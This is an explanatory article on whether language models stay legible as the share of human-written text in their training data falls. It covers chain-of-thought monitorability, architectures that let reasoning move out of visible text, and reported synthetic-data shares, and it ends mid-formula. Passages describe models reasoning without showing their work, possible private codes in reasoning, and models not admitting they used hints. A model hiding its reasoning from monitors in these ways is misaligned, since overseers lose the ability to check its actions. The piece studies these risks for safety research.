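# Whether language models stay understandable as human-written text becomes a smaller part of their training data

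## Why learning from human text is thought to make models understandable

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It gets most of its abilities from learning to predict text, and in the technology's early years people had written nearly all of that text. Many researchers think this history makes language models easier to understand than other AI systems. The models work in human language, so a person can read what they write while working out an answer, and can search their internal activity for concepts people already have. Human-text grounding is the tie to human communication that this training gives a model.

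Developers now also train models on text that models generated in whole or in part (synthetic data), computer programs, images, video, simulations, and the models' own attempts at problems. Dilution means a fall in the human-written share of training data, which can happen even while the amount of human text grows.

Whether models become harder to understand as the share of human text shrinks matters mostly for safety. Developers let models act on their own for long stretches, and reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a mistake or an unauthorised action. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of the research uses the word more narrowly, to mean how reliably an observer can tell these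 things from the written reasoning.

### How a model learns from text

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the network over a huge corpus and adjust its weights after each prediction to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network's score is its cross-entropy, which is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, is easier to interpret. Lower is better for both.

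Suppose people follow "a cup of" with "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10% of the time, while a model gives each word a probability of one half. The model's cross-entropy is ln 2, about 0.69, and its perplexity is 2, the same as for a coin toss. A model that matched people's habits would have a cross-entropy of 0.33, because people themselves vary. The gap of about 0.37 is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a true distribution P and a model Q, it is the sum of P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x, and it is zero when the two are identical. Because the variation among people is fixed, lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence between the corpus and the model by the same amount.

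That formula applies to any text, whether or not people wrote it. Pretraining teaches a model to match its whole corpus, so if people wrote only 60% of the corpus, the model also learns to match the other 40%. A large enough network can still learn the human part accurately, because it can learn to continue a letter as letter-writers do and a log file as log files usually continue.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape the model's behaviour and reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to predict text, but from a chosen set of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), the model writes its own attempt at a problem, and a program instead of a person checks the final answer and rewards the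 model if it is correct. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) analyses a version in which a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of how the preceding reasoning reads.

That reasoning is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and developers now train "reasoning models" to do so at length. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as a loop. The network M reads the whole sequence S, produces one token, appends it and repeats: S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where ⊕ means "append". The network could recompute from the text anything else that passes from one step to the next.

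Within a single step, the network's activity consists of long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers treat a concept such as "dog" as a vector, a particular pattern in those numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether the activations carry a concept chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, so it can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that doesn't need concepts chosen in advance. It splits the activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. People then try to label these features, but there may be some that nobody can name.

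### The argument in steps

The case for human-text grounding runs roughly as follows:

1. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text that people wrote.
2. People mostly write so that others will understand them, and so they rely on shared words and shared concepts.
3. To predict such text well, a network has to track what the words mean to the people who use them, and it acquires something close to their concepts.
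4. When the network generates reasoning of its own, it uses words in the way it learned, and people can read the result.
5. Later training does not push hard enough in any other direction to undo this.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the best-known statement of this view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers from the leading AI companies, government institutes and universities. They write that models learn a strong "natural language prior" during pretraining, a tendency to use words in the chain of thought much as people use them. They also write that on hard enough tasks, a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, must use the chain of thought as working memory. Because of the natural language prior, they argue, people can by default understand what the model writes there. They call these last two claims together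 the externalized reasoning property.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a model's meanings for tokens should mimic human meanings, because those meanings help predict what humans write. This requires that training directly push the text to imitate human writing or to look good to human judges, and that other pressures stay weak. The chain of thought of a model with only pretraining and instruction training meets both conditions, so they rank it highest of six cases. Reasoning models rank lower because reinforcement learning also shapes their chains of thought to be useful for reaching answers, whether or not a reader can understand them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge, without having measured it, that this pressure is much weaker than that of pretraining in current models, and they add that this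 could change if reinforcement learning is scaled up substantially.

Korbak and colleagues had raised the same worry. Earlier training methods shaped models almost entirely with data that people had produced or evaluated. Reinforcement learning on outcomes does not, and they warn that "this shift away from human data might qualitatively change" how monitorable chains of thought are. The passage concerns rewards that don't depend on how the reasoning reads. It does not mention synthetic text, which need not have the same effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* is broader and lists changes in "data sources" among the things researchers fear could weaken monitorability.

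Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a reason to think some synthetic data is harmless. They note that the prior can be transitive, meaning that a model trained only to imitate something that itself came only from human text would still pick up human meanings. A paraphrase of a newspaper article by a model that learned from newspapers might then keep most of the original's grounding. This reasoning does not extend to data shaped by a game engine or a program that checks answers.

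### Readable reasoning and readable internals

Legibility, or how well people can understand a model, can refer to its reasoning or its internals. Reasoning is readable if people can follow the chain of thought, and internals are readable if people can match the activations to human concepts with probes, autoencoders or similar tools. The grounding argument is much stronger for reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rank internal activations last because no training signal pushes them to resemble language, so any match with human concepts has to arise indirectly.

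A model can therefore write clear English while its internals stay obscure. Conversely, researchers can find something like the concept "apple" inside an image classifier, even though it writes no reasoning. Levy and colleagues give an example in which the text misleads. The Catalan numbers are a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each computed from those before it. A program could write them as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, adding ten to each number when it writes and subtracting ten when it reads. An outsider would misread the written sequence, but a probe might still find the true values inside, since the program has to recover them before it can calculate the next one.

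Chains of thought were very readable in 2025, at least on the surface. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI grader score the reasoning of five models on difficult problems that the models had answered correctly. One score, from 0 to 4, measured how easily a user could follow the text. A second measured how fully the text included the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. All five models scored above 97% of the maximum for being easy to follow and above 95% for completeness. The lapses were mild: repetitive passages, skipped derivations, and an occasional switch into Chinese by DeepSeek-R1.

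Text that a reader can follow may still leave out what produced the answer. Levy and colleagues point out that the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 are all necessary for computing 42 but do not explain how to compute it. In 2025, Anthropic tested for such omissions by giving two reasoning models a hint about the answer, and found that the models did not reliably admit using it. Researchers studying dilution would miss this kind of failure if they only checked whether the text still looks like good English.

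### Where the steps are weak

People rarely predict text, and they do it poorly. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post on an AI alignment forum, calls it "a really weird non-human task". A good predictor has to match exactly how often people choose each of several phrasings that mean the same thing. The input is also strange, because the word "tree" can be any of four unrelated tokens depending on spacing and capital letters, while a woodland tree and a family tree share the same tokens. Much internet text also consists of log files and other machine output that nobody wrote for a reader, so the second step already failed for part of the corpus before anyone worried about synthetic data.

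The post's main objection is that a network can learn a human concept without using it to reason about the world. People have some procedure for deciding whether a thing is a tree, and a convincing fake can fool it. A network that predicts what people write benefits from modeling that procedure, including its mistakes. But it may use this model only to predict people, and form its best guesses about the world in quite different terms. A probe for "tree" would then succeed but reveal little about how the network reaches its conclusions. According to the post, the two sets of concepts will probably drift further apart as models grow more capable, whether or not the training data changes.

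A model can learn some of the skill of predicting human text without training on human text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a transformer pretrained only on artificial sequences. These sequences come from a system of variables that influence one another over time, and they imitate general statistics of natural text, such as a few very common tokens and a long tail of rare ones. When the transformer is then given real text, it predicts natural language from context. This result does not show whether such a network has anything like a human concept of a promise, but it does make predicting our language weaker evidence that a model learned our meanings from us.

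Even a model with human concepts might not write its reasoning in them. Levy and colleagues ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds, with time to add one word before each reset. A person in that position would soon use abbreviations and private marks, and would do several steps mentally for each word on the board. This shows only that a private code is possible. The natural language prior is a reason to expect that models mostly do not use one, because they start from ordinary usage. To check for one, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe replacing a model's reasoning with a paraphrase that keeps the human meaning and seeing whether its answers get worse. If they do, the model may have been relying on something in the wording that a human reader does not see, though unfamiliar phrasing can also make answers worse when no hidden meaning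 has been lost.

The claim that later training leaves the prior intact is the most open to challenge. Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR in principle sets no limit on how far a model can move from human language, but only experiments can show how far models actually move.

### Other explanations for legibility

Models and people may share concepts because they learn about the same world. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has features that almost any capable learner will come to represent. On this view, human text is one convenient way to learn concepts that models could also have learned from photographs or sensor readings. A team at MIT proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that very different models are converging on one shared representation. The team's senior author, Phillip Isola, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision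 models are "both shadows of the same world." The evidence comes from checking whether concepts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in another, as EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* explains. Not everyone accepts the conclusion, and one dispute is over which of a model's many internal representations to compare.

A weaker version seems easier to defend. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, another forum post, compares concepts to the body shape that sharks and dolphins evolved separately. It argues that similar learners under similar pressures arrive at similar solutions, but only while those conditions hold. Some conditions are nearly universal, such as the laws of physics and the need to compress information. Training on human text gives a model more conditions in common with people. According to the post, aliens who lived at our scale would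 probably have categories like solid objects, containers and tools. Their categories would probably overlap more with ours, down to chairs, money and promises, if they studied the Earth or trained on human data.

The post also shows that the overlap between a model's concepts and human ones can be shallow. Ordinary image classifiers label a picture of an apple as people do, but a change people can barely see can make them label the same picture a toaster. Training on several resolutions at once brought the concepts much closer to human ones. The remaining errors also made sense to people. For example, altering an image of a cloud so that it was classified as a mountain added a dark contour and turned the white of the cloud into snow.

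If this is right, models trained on a smaller share of human text should lose some human concepts more readily than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential risk site, sorts concepts by how likely an advanced system is to keep the human version. There may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are likely to change, as they have among people since the ancient Greeks. Others, like the pawn in chess, exist only because people invented an activity that needed them. A model that learned mostly from video and simulation might keep the human concept of a dog but lose those of a pawn and a promise. Concepts in physics would change because the system was more capable, so training it only on human text would not prevent the change.

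A different explanation, which concerns the reasoning text, is based on the model's architecture. Within one step, information in a transformer flows only upward through a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation in which each stage needs the previous result has to pass through the written tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest run of consecutive simple operations a network can perform between two points that people can read. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper limits from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

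In a standard transformer, that limit grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. In a recurrent network, which passes hidden state from token to token, it grows in proportion to the length. If a model feeds its raw activations back in place of words, and nobody can interpret them, the limit for one pass is multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. A permanent memory of such activations removes the limit. A model may use far less than its design permits, but a change of design could still move reasoning out of sight even if the training data stayed the same. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times before each token, and reports that monitorability fell on certain tasks as the number of loops rose. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the difficulty of the task explained the decline. The comparison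 varied the looping within the same two models, so the training data is unlikely to be the cause.

Architecture can only partly replace grounding in human text as an explanation for readable reasoning. It explains why some information must appear in the text, but not why people can read it. Korbak and colleagues note that a model could in principle give its tokens meanings that nobody can decode. If something besides architecture keeps the reasoning readable, the natural language prior is the obvious candidate, so the shrinking share of human text in training data still matters.

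OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, which predict text better, can do more reasoning without writing anything down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for this relationship. Learning to predict human text is supposed to ground a model in human language, but it also reduces the model's need to reason in that language where people can see it. If a model trained on a smaller share of human text predicts text badly, it might write out more of its reasoning because it is weaker.

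This is why comparing old models with new ones cannot settle whether the grounding argument is right. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK institute's pre-release tests that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text, and draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. Newer models tend to differ from older ones in their data, reinforcement learning, architecture and general ability all at once. Unlike the rival explanations, the grounding argument predicts that legibility falls as the human share of the training data falls, even at equal capability, but this can be tested only if the other differences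 are held constant.

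## How much of the training data people still write

Testing that prediction requires knowing how much of a model's training data people wrote. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish this for their leading models. Some developers of open models publish something close to it. According to the most detailed reports from 2026, models wrote or rewrote roughly 40% to 50% of the pretraining text. These percentages need careful interpretation because developers call texts with very different amounts of human work "synthetic".

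### What people contribute to each kind of data

People can supply the content of a text, its wording, both or neither. On that basis, training data falls into six kinds:

- *Written by people.* Books, web pages, forum posts and hand-written programs.
- *Rewritten by a model from human text.* People supplied the content and the model chose the words. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA had models rephrase web pages, translate pages from nine languages into English and revise Wikipedia articles for clarity.
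- *Composed by a model from a seed.* People supplied a starting point, such as a topic, and the model did the rest. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes about 14 million programming problems that a model composed from combinations of just 91 concepts.
- *Generated by a model and checked by a program.* NVIDIA took theorems from online mathematics forums, had models restate and prove them in a formal language, and kept only proofs that the proof checker accepted.
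- *Recorded from the world.* Photographs, video and sensor readings. People choose where to point the camera, but nobody writes what it records.
- *Simulated.* People write the rules of a game or a physics simulator, and a program works out what follows from them.

The boundaries are blurry, especially between rewriting and composing. A model that turns an article into questions and answers has to add something. For one dataset in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, a model read a scientific passage for inspiration, wrote a hard question, and answered it without seeing the passage again. People supplied the topics of the 4.3 million resulting examples, but little else. At the other extreme, NVIDIA used a model to remove menus and other clutter from web pages about programming without changing the code or equations, which left text written almost entirely by people.

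### Share, amount and order

The human share of a corpus is the fraction of its tokens that people wrote, and the human amount is the number of those tokens. A developer who adds 15 trillion synthetic tokens to 15 trillion human ones halves the share without changing the amount. The model still has as much human language to learn from, but only half of its training now moves it towards human usage. The grounding argument could depend on either quantity. If it depends on the amount, a large enough model can train on a great deal of synthetic text without harm.

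The number of tokens a model trains on can also exceed the number in the corpus, because developers repeat some texts. NVIDIA (2026) lists 14.8 trillion tokens of data for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, but pretrained it on about 20 trillion. If a model trains on the same books four times, they count four times towards the human-written share of its training tokens, though the corpus contains no more human writing.

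Developers usually save what they consider their best text for the end of pretraining. NVIDIA switched to a higher-quality mixture 94% of the way through for Nemotron 3 Nano, at 80% for Super and at about 75% for Ultra. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a test in which NVIDIA took a partly trained Nano model and added model-written factual questions to its last 100 billion tokens, which is 0.4% of a full run. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40% to 50%. Late additions can therefore have a visible effect on a model even if they barely change the overall share of human-written text. NVIDIA did not try the same questions earlier in training, so the test does not show whether they had more effect because they came late.

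### What developers disclose

In July 2024, Meta reported that it had used no model-generated text to pretrain Llama 3.1, whose largest version was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That December, Microsoft released Phi-4, a much smaller model trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 40% were synthetic, 15% were rewritten web pages, 15% were filtered web pages, 20% were code, and 10% came from acquired sources.

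About 40% of the training data for Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI, was synthetic, assuming that all the synthetic text generated for the project went into the data mix. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, write that a data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. The full mix contained 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee trained the model on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web pages. Most of the rest came from similar rewriting of code and of text in other languages, so nearly all the synthetic text began as existing documents.

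NVIDIA gives a finer breakdown in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. It pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens of one mixture and then 5 trillion of another. The categories it labels synthetic make up 47.4% of the first mixture and 43.3% of the second, or about 46% overall. This is a minimum, because the code and mathematics categories also contain some model-written text. About two thirds of the synthetic text is rewritten web pages, and the rest is mostly examples of tasks with answers.

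Rewritten web pages made up 32.7% of the first mixture, about twice the share of original ones (16.5%). Leaving aside code and mathematics, human prose in its original wording made up at most about 30%. That rose to about 34% in the second mixture, used at the end of pretraining, mainly because NVIDIA increased the share of PDF documents from 5% to 13%.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open-source models, lists about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in total. Most models in the family trained on 22 trillion tokens, so about 45% of their training data was synthetic. Nearly 17% of the corpus is worked problems with the reasoning written out. The developers did not check most of the synthetic text, because strict checking would have discarded too much and made the data less varied. They wanted this text to do more than imitate human writing, and describe their goal as to "expand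 the model's support beyond natural data", meaning to widen the range of text that the model treats as plausible.

The worked problems matter to the grounding argument because people rarely write out every step of their thinking. These problems make up 17% of the 22-trillion-token corpus, or about 3.7 trillion tokens. A model trained on that much reasoning text learns what written reasoning looks like largely from other models, before any reinforcement learning begins.

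| Model | Pretraining tokens | Synthetic share | Main kind of synthetic text | Tokens left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 0% | none | 15.6 trillion |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 10 trillion | 55% | composed | 4.5 trillion |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion | about 40% | rewritten | about 10 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 20 trillion | at least 46% | rewritten | at most 10.7 trillion |
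| K2-Horizon, most models (2026) | 22 trillion | about 45% | mixed, much of it reasoning | about 12 trillion |

The last column shows the amount of nominally human text, including code. All four later models were trained on less of it than Llama 3.1 was, so the amount of human text may have fallen along with its share. But five models from five developers are weak evidence of a trend, and developers may have become more selective about human text for reasons unrelated to synthetic data. Although the percentages in the last three rows are similar, Trinity Large was trained mostly on human content reworded by a model, while K2-Horizon was trained on a good deal of text whose content also came from models.

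Outsiders can check the composition of the training data for one other recent model, Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI released its 5.9-trillion-token corpus in November 2025. Many developers disclose much less. Alibaba reported that it trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens but not what share of them people wrote. xAI and Mistral released Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2 without giving even a total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also keep their mixtures private, so outsiders can't tell whether the most widely used models were trained on more or less human text than the open ones. Researchers therefore have to study dilution on open models, and their results may not carry over to models whose data is private.

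Even a developer may not know exactly where its training text came from. About 70% of the 12.5-trillion-token corpus for *Motif 3* (2026) comes from NVIDIA's public collection, and NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen models for much of the rewriting in that collection. A third company's model therefore learned partly from Alibaba's models, though its developers didn't have to run them.

### Why developers turned to synthetic text

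The usual explanation is that human text is running out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. This "effective" stock leaves out text too poor to train on and allows for training on the same text more than once. The study forecasts that if trends continued, developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they trained models on unusually large amounts of text for their size.

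The forecast depends on demand growing far faster than supply. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year and the data used for training by 200%, which means tripling annually. If training sets had tripled every year from Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens, they would pass the estimated stock of 300 trillion in early 2027. The disclosed runs have grown much more slowly. K2-Horizon used 22 trillion tokens, about 7% of the estimated stock, and nearly half of them were synthetic. The developers of these open models had not run out of human text when they turned to synthetic data, but the same may not be true of companies that disclose nothing.

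Developers were short of good human text, or at least of text that passed their own filters. NVIDIA filtered and deduplicated English web pages from twelve years of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and was left with 3.36 trillion tokens, not counting a later batch of undisclosed size. It added another 2.1 trillion tokens by applying five rewriting prompts to pages that its filters had rated second-best. Each page could then appear in other forms, such as a summary or a list of questions, which gives the model more variety than training on the same page again.

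Cost must also be a factor, though the developers write little about prices in their reports. Sirovatka and colleagues describe a project with limited time and computing power, but its supplier could still generate 8 trillion tokens, or around 6 trillion words. People writing 2,000 words a day, 250 days a year, would need about 12 million working years to produce as much.

Synthetic text can also fill specific gaps. NVIDIA reports that adding a set of legal texts and questions, many of them written by a model, raised a partly trained model's average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. Results like this explain why developers keep adding synthetic data, but they are weaker evidence of its general quality. Many of the new questions closely resemble those in public benchmarks, so some of the gain probably comes from practice at a particular kind of question.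 NVIDIA built other synthetic datasets directly from benchmarks' training examples.

The share of human-written text may not keep falling indefinitely. The K2-Horizon developers found that mathematics and question-and-answer data helped small models quickly but then stopped helping, "while web text pays off as model capacity grows". If this holds at larger sizes, the biggest models may keep a higher share of human-written text than the small models researchers use for most of their experiments.

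### AI-written text on the web

So far "human" has meant "not labelled as synthetic". But developers collect much of their human text from the web, where people now publish a lot of model-written text. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, from January 2021 to July 2026, and ran the text through Open Pangram, a model trained to detect AI writing.

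The detector flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot, but many pages in the snapshot were too old for a chatbot to have written them. Among pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it flagged 35%. Only 10% to 15% of web pages carry a date that software can read, and those pages are not a random selection, so the 35% figure may not hold for new pages in general. However, Pew Research Center notes that Dolezal and colleagues, who used the Internet Archive, also arrived at 35% for newly published websites.

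AI-written text is spread unevenly across the web. In early 2026 the detector flagged about 9% of pages on .com, 5% on .org and around 1% on .edu and .gov. A developer who favours university and government sites will collect much less AI-written text than one who doesn't select by type of site.

Detectors flag some human-written pages and miss some AI-written ones. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms. In July 2026 it flagged 10%. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches every AI-written page, the true share that month was (10 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 9.1%. If it instead misses one AI-written page in ten, the true share was (10 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 10.1%. Errors of this size hardly change the estimate, although the false alarm rate could have risen since 2022 if people have picked up phrasing from chatbots.

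Verdicts on individual pages are much less reliable. Pew ran 62,370 of the pages through a second, commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed in 96% of cases. But most pages are written by people, so two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. If both detectors flagged equally many pages, each one passed roughly a third of the pages the other flagged. A developer who tried to remove AI-written pages with such a tool would throw out a good deal of human writing and keep a good deal of AI writing.

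The study also flagged pages that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), so a flagged page may be one that a person drafted and a chatbot polished. Such a page belongs with the rewritten text in terms of what people contributed.

Trinity Large illustrates how unlabelled AI text adds to the labelled kind. If 40% of its tokens are synthetic, 60% are nominally human. If one in ten of those is AI-written, the human share falls to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The true share is probably higher, since Arcee trained the model before July 2026 and web corpora usually include many pages from before ChatGPT. Pew also counted pages, whereas developers count tokens, and one long page can hold as many tokens as fifty short ones. Developers also filter pages before training, and it is hard to know whether their filters favour AI writing or remove it. During one training run, NVIDIA found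 that its quality filters had been giving high scores to machine-translated advertisements and small talk.

If a developer instead drew the nominally human 60% entirely from recently published pages, and AI wrote 35% of those pages, the human share would be 39%. Old web pages are therefore becoming more valuable as a source of text that people certainly wrote, but their number is fixed.

### Post-training

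People write even less of the text used in post-training. NVIDIA's supervised fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3 Nano includes conversations in which one model simulates a user with a task, another acts as the assistant, and a third simulates the software the assistant operates. Another model judges whether all three behaved sensibly. In other datasets, people wrote the opening request, the mathematics problem or the bug report, and a model wrote everything after it.

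Fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the two main fine-tuning stages used at most about 70 billion tokens, or 0.35% of the pretraining total. Reinforcement learning is harder to measure because the model produces the text as it trains. For Nano, NVIDIA used two sets of mathematics problems, with 17,000 and 104,000 tasks, and 22,000 programming tasks. Somebody writes each problem once, but the model can attempt it many times, producing thousands of tokens of reasoning each time.

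Developers are using more compute for post-training, though they seldom say how much. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports a significant increase over the previous generation but gives no figure, and it calls the model NVIDIA's first effort to scale up reinforcement learning. NVIDIA trained Super on 21 kinds of task environment. For Ultra, it added a step in which more than ten specialised models guide the main model, token by token, through its own attempts. No person needs to have written or read the reasoning in that step, so even a model pretrained only on human text could learn much of its reasoning style from other models and from itself.

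## Training on text that a model has rewritten or composed

For some recent open models, other models wrote nearly half of the pretraining text. How much this weakens the connection to human language depends on whether the generating model restated a whole page written by a person (rephrasing) or supplied the content itself from a short seed (composition).

### How the two methods work

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, used both methods with the same generator, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. To rephrase a page from Common Crawl, they used separate prompts to have the generator write a full article with the same content in Wikipedia-style English and a list of questions and answers that covered everything on the page. They discarded outputs that were far too long or too short, and the rest averaged about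 550 tokens.

They also began with a web page when composing text, but the generator read it only once, to write an outline for a ten-chapter textbook aimed at schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. It then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises and answers. One sample outline, for a textbook called "The Baltimore Orioles' Spring Training", mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the baseball team's two training fields. The generator then had to write a chapter about those fields without any source to correct the error.

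An invented forum post shows what each method keeps:

> Don't waste money on descaler. My nan used vinegar, one part to two of water, boiled it, left it an hour, rinsed twice. Kitchen stank of chips all day but the kettle came up like new. Not an aluminium one though. She ruined hers.

A rephrased version might read:

> White vinegar is a cheap alternative to commercial descaler. You can boil one part vinegar with two parts water in the kettle, leave it for one hour and rinse twice. This creates a strong smell. The method is not suitable for aluminium kettles.

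A model that received only the topic "removing limescale" might compose this:

> Limescale consists mainly of calcium carbonate, which hard water leaves behind when heated. Acids such as vinegar dissolve it. Exercise: a kettle holds 1.5 litres. How much vinegar do you need to fill it with equal parts of vinegar and water? Answer: 0.75 litres.

| In the human post | Rephrased | Composed |
|---|---|---|
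| Ordinary meanings of the words | kept | kept |
| Subject | kept | kept |
| Quantities and steps | kept | replaced by the model's own |
| Warning about aluminium | kept | lost |
| How the writer knows | lost | lost |
| Attitude and odd details | lost | lost |

The rephrased version is easier to follow, and someone who only wants a clean kettle loses little by reading it. But the generator dropped "she ruined hers", which gave the reader a reason to believe the warning, and added the word "white".

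Real rewrites contain worse mistakes. Kang and colleagues print rewrites of a shop's page for a Porsche engine part. The Wikipedia-style version turns the page's fragments into proper sentences, but adds that the part is an ideal choice for owners who want better performance, which the page did not claim. The shop had written "Bolts in stock location", meaning that the part bolts on where the original one was. In the question-and-answer version, the generator treated "bolts" as a noun and wrote a question about where to install them. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese text, reports that rewriting can slightly lower scores on general knowledge, and suggests that the rewriter sometimes distorts facts. These errors are harder to notice than those on a messy web page because the sentences around them are fluent.

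### Mixing synthetic and human text

For each kind of synthetic text, Kang and colleagues trained models on mixtures that were 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% synthetic, with unfiltered web pages making up the rest. Across the whole project, they trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They scored each model by its loss (cross-entropy) on text from 15 sources written mostly by people, including Wikipedia, novels, court opinions and film subtitles. The study is useful for the grounding argument because a lower loss on such text means a smaller KL divergence between human usage and the model.

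They summarised the runs with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constants A, B, α, β and E come from fitting the formula to the runs. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. A simpler version of the formula, for models of one billion parameters, was fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens. It predicted the loss of the 200-billion-token runs with an average error of 0.41%.

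| | 33% synthetic | 67% synthetic | 100% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased pages | better than web text alone | about as good as 33%, slightly worse in larger models | no better than web text alone |
| Composed textbooks | better after about 20 billion tokens | worse than web text alone | much worse |

At the larger data budgets, models trained on a mix containing one-third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rephrased text at any scale they consider foreseeable. The results for textbook-style generated text resembled what theories of model collapse predict, although each model went through only one round of learning from a generator's output. The projections beyond the tested sizes are less reliable, because the joint formula gives textbook-only training a lower irreducible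 loss than web text, but textbook-only training did clearly worse in the actual runs.

So models trained on data with one third less human text predicted human text better. A likely explanation is that the unfiltered web pages were a weak baseline, because they are full of menus and sales fragments like the Porsche page, while the test texts are mostly tidy prose. Similar vocabulary does not explain the result, since the web pages were closer to the test texts in word frequency than any synthetic set was, and the synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words.

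*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison harder by starting from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. The study used only pages archived before 2023, so that little of the "human" text would be AI-written. Of the four shares of rewritten text tried, 32% still worked best for the largest model, which had 22 billion parameters. With that share, the model needed 0.983 bits to encode each byte of the test text, compared with 1.061 when trained on human pages alone.

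Their formula suggests why a mixture can beat either ingredient. They replace the constant E with a term that depends on R, the share of training tokens that are rewrites:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

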